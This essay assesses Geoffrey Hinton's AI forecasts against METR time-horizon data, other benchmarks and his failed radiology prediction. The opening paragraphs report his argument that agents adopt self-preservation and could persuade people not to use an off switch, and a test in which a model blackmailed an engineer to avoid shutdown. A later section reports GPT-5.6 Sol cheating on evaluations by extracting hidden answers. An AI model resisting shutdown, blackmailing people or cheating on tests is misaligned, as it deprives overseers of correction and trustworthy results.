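Hinton told TMTPost that an AI agent, meaning a system that acts in the world as well as answering questions, has to be able to set itself sub-goals, just as someone who wants to get to America first has to get to an airport. He argued that staying in existence is a useful sub-goal for almost any task, because an agent that no longer exists can't finish anything, and that a clever agent will work this out even if nobody gave it the goal. He doesn't expect an off switch to help, because a system much better than people at persuasion can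 talk whoever controls the switch out of using it. In Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, he compares people facing such a system to three-year-olds dealing with adults.

As evidence, Hinton cites a test in which a model learned from emails that an engineer might turn it off and that he was having an affair. The model then threatened to expose him. Researchers had invented the situation and left the model few other options, so the test shows that a model can reason its way to blackmail but is weak evidence of how often models would do so.

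LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, denies that intelligence leads to a desire for control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals evolved a drive to survive and dominate because they had to compete. Machines did not evolve, so they will have such drives only if people build them in. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence brings ambition with it, but a weaker one against Hinton, whose agent wants to survive only because surviving helps it do the job people gave it. LeCun also argues that designers can build in limits that the system must respect whatever its task, so the remaining disagreement is about whether they can do this reliably.

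Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, doubts it for a different reason. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people.

Hinton doesn't treat the premise as certain. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* reports his December 2024 estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe within three decades. A year later he told TMTPost that people who are very confident of either a good or a bad outcome are "crazy". He also said he could now imagine a good outcome, in which developers build AI to care about people as a mother cares for her baby. He says a baby's control over its mother is the only case he knows of in which something much less intelligent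 controls something more intelligent.

Control could in principle improve as quickly as capability, and Hinton wants governments to make sure it does. According to Huxiu, he favours making companies prove that a powerful model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. He thinks there may be only a year or two left to set this up.

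## How has the extrapolation held up since 2023?

Five years from Hinton's interview is the spring of 2028, so a verdict in December 2026, with nearly three-quarters of that time gone, is only interim. Hinton also named no measure, so anyone checking his extrapolation has to choose one. It has to cover models from about 2018 onward, and it can't have a maximum score that models are about to reach, as the school science questions did. The best candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

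### How to measure a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks. The shortest takes a person about a second, and the longest takes more than 20 hours. A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

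On this curve, the odds of success are the horizon divided by the task's length, raised to a power that METR estimates for each model. If the horizon is an hour and the power is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task. Real models have flatter curves than this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but its 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

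A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Hinton used the same figure on CNN that December.

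### What the two rules would have forecast

The earliest model METR measured, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4 came out four years later, shortly before Hinton's interview, and METR's January 2026 update puts its horizon at 3.5 minutes. The horizon grew by almost 3.5 minutes in those four years, or about 105-fold. Over the next four years, linear extrapolation would add another 3.5 minutes, while exponential extrapolation would multiply the horizon by 105 again.

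| Model | Date | Measured horizon | Linear rule | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.8 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 6.0 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | about 40 hours | 6.7 minutes | 4.2 hours |

The last row is the roughest. It comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which presented new tests of public models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

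Both rules were too low, though the exponential rule came much closer. The linear rule, which is the literal reading of Hinton's words, was too low by a factor of more than 300 in the last row. By the spring of 2028, the linear rule would give 8 minutes and the exponential rule about 24 hours, which models have apparently passed already.

The starting figures are shaky, though, because the comparison mixes two versions of the test. METR did not retest GPT-2 on its newer tasks, which would have required big changes to the testing software. On the older version, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. From that figure, the exponential rule gives 9.5 hours for late 2026 and 64 hours for the spring of 2028, which models have not yet reached. The linear rule's predictions are far off on both versions.

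All of this is hindsight, and a forecast made beforehand is a harder test. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She guessed 24, because growth might have sped up, and put the top of her range at about 40, a working week, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she thought her forecast was much too low.

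### How far to trust the numbers

Longer time horizons are harder to measure reliably. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours on that set was unreliable. The November update added longer tasks partly for this reason.

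Cheating makes the time horizon even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Even the lowest is more than four times the horizon of about 2.6 hours that the exponential rule gives for that month.

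Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

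GPT-4 started near the bottom of that easy stretch, at 3.5 minutes, and getting from there to 30 minutes multiplies the horizon by about 8.6 without much gain in ability. Without that factor, the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 drops from about 200-fold to 24-fold, compared with 30-fold under the exponential rule. The choice of units may therefore explain much of the growth beyond the exponential rule, but not all of it. The horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to twelve hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, a doubling time of under three and a half months, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch.

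The rate of growth is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

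### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Companies can most easily train models on this kind of task, by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

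METR's November update included some of those harder tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had tried six models on its real work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

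The writer Ramez Naam goes further. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison for September 2026 implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. (Forecasters had converted a general index of ability into METR's units to get the extrapolated numbers, so METR did not measure them.)

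A gap of that size alone would not count against Hinton's argument, which is about change. If real work were always 40 times harder than tidy tasks, AI could still improve at the same rate on both. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Although four months is a short period, this finding is the best evidence against treating METR's growth rate as the growth rate of AI in general.

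Two tests that began after 2023 help fill the gap, though they can't show whether AI has matched the change from 2018 to 2023, because they have no scores from those years. Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, with questions from specialists in many academic fields. The best model scored 8%, partly because they had selected questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. Even allowing for the tools and the selection, that is a very large rise in 22 months. Only about 26 points remain, so the exam can't record another rise of that size.

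The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues launched in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work because it tests AI on real paid freelance projects. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while GPT-6 Astra reached about 21%. Because people judge the work, this improvement weakens the objection that AI has improved only on tasks a program can grade, though the best model still fails more than half of the projects.

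### Steady or speeding up?

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

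The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved sharply the other way on 10 November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave the authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. The update put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

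METR had published an estimate of that kind five days earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

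The two companies may simply differ, and they use different indexes. Their disagreement matters less to Hinton's argument than it seems to, because the argument needs only a steady rate. Google DeepMind's report, the more cautious of the two, describes a steady rate. If METR and the AI Futures Project are right, Hinton's extrapolation was too conservative.

### Hinton's own dates

Hinton's forecasts of when AI will become smarter than people are easier to compare as calendar years.

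| When he held the view | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2022 | 30 to 50 years, or longer | 2052 to 2072, or later |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |
| January 2026 | about 10 years | about 2036 |

Hinton posted his 2023 forecast on Twitter two days after the Times article: "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." The earliest date in that range is 2028, which is also when one five-year step of his extrapolation ends.

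He moved his dates by decades in the months before the interview and then barely moved them for almost three years. The 2023 and 2025 ranges end within a year of each other, and "about 10 years" from January 2026 is in the middle of both. This suggests that AI's progress between 2023 and 2025 was about what he expected, though he may just have been subtracting a year from an old answer. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, was closer than expected. He seems to have moved his dates earlier again, though he gave no number.

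### The radiologists

Hinton's best-known failed forecast dates from 2016, when he said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He reasoned that a neural network could get far more experience than a doctor, an early version of his point about the doctor with 100 million patients.

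The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in 2026. AI has become good at parts of the job but falls well short of outdoing radiologists in general. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than radiologists without it, and had 44% less reading. But radiologists still made the decisions in that trial, and breast screening is one narrow task. Deena Mousa, writing in Works in Progress in 2025, describes programs that each look for a few conditions and often do worse on scans from hospitals outside their training data.

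Hinton was much less accurate about jobs. Mousa reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than ten years before. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Mousa cites one count in which radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting scans and the rest on tasks like advising other doctors and talking to patients. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. A medical graduate who began radiology training in 2016 despite Hinton's prediction would have qualified in about 2021, when there were plenty of vacancies.

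Hinton told the Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has also admitted he was off by a factor of two or three. Multiplying his five years by that factor moves the date to between 2026 and 2031, which is a reasonable correction to his forecast of what the programs could do. It doesn't justify the advice to stop training radiologists, because demand for them rose while the programs improved.

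Hinton's 2023 remark was about what AI can do, so his earlier mistake about ability is the relevant one. If he were off by the same factor again, the change he expected by 2028 would arrive between 2033 and 2038. On METR's tasks, at least, progress so far has been faster than he expected.
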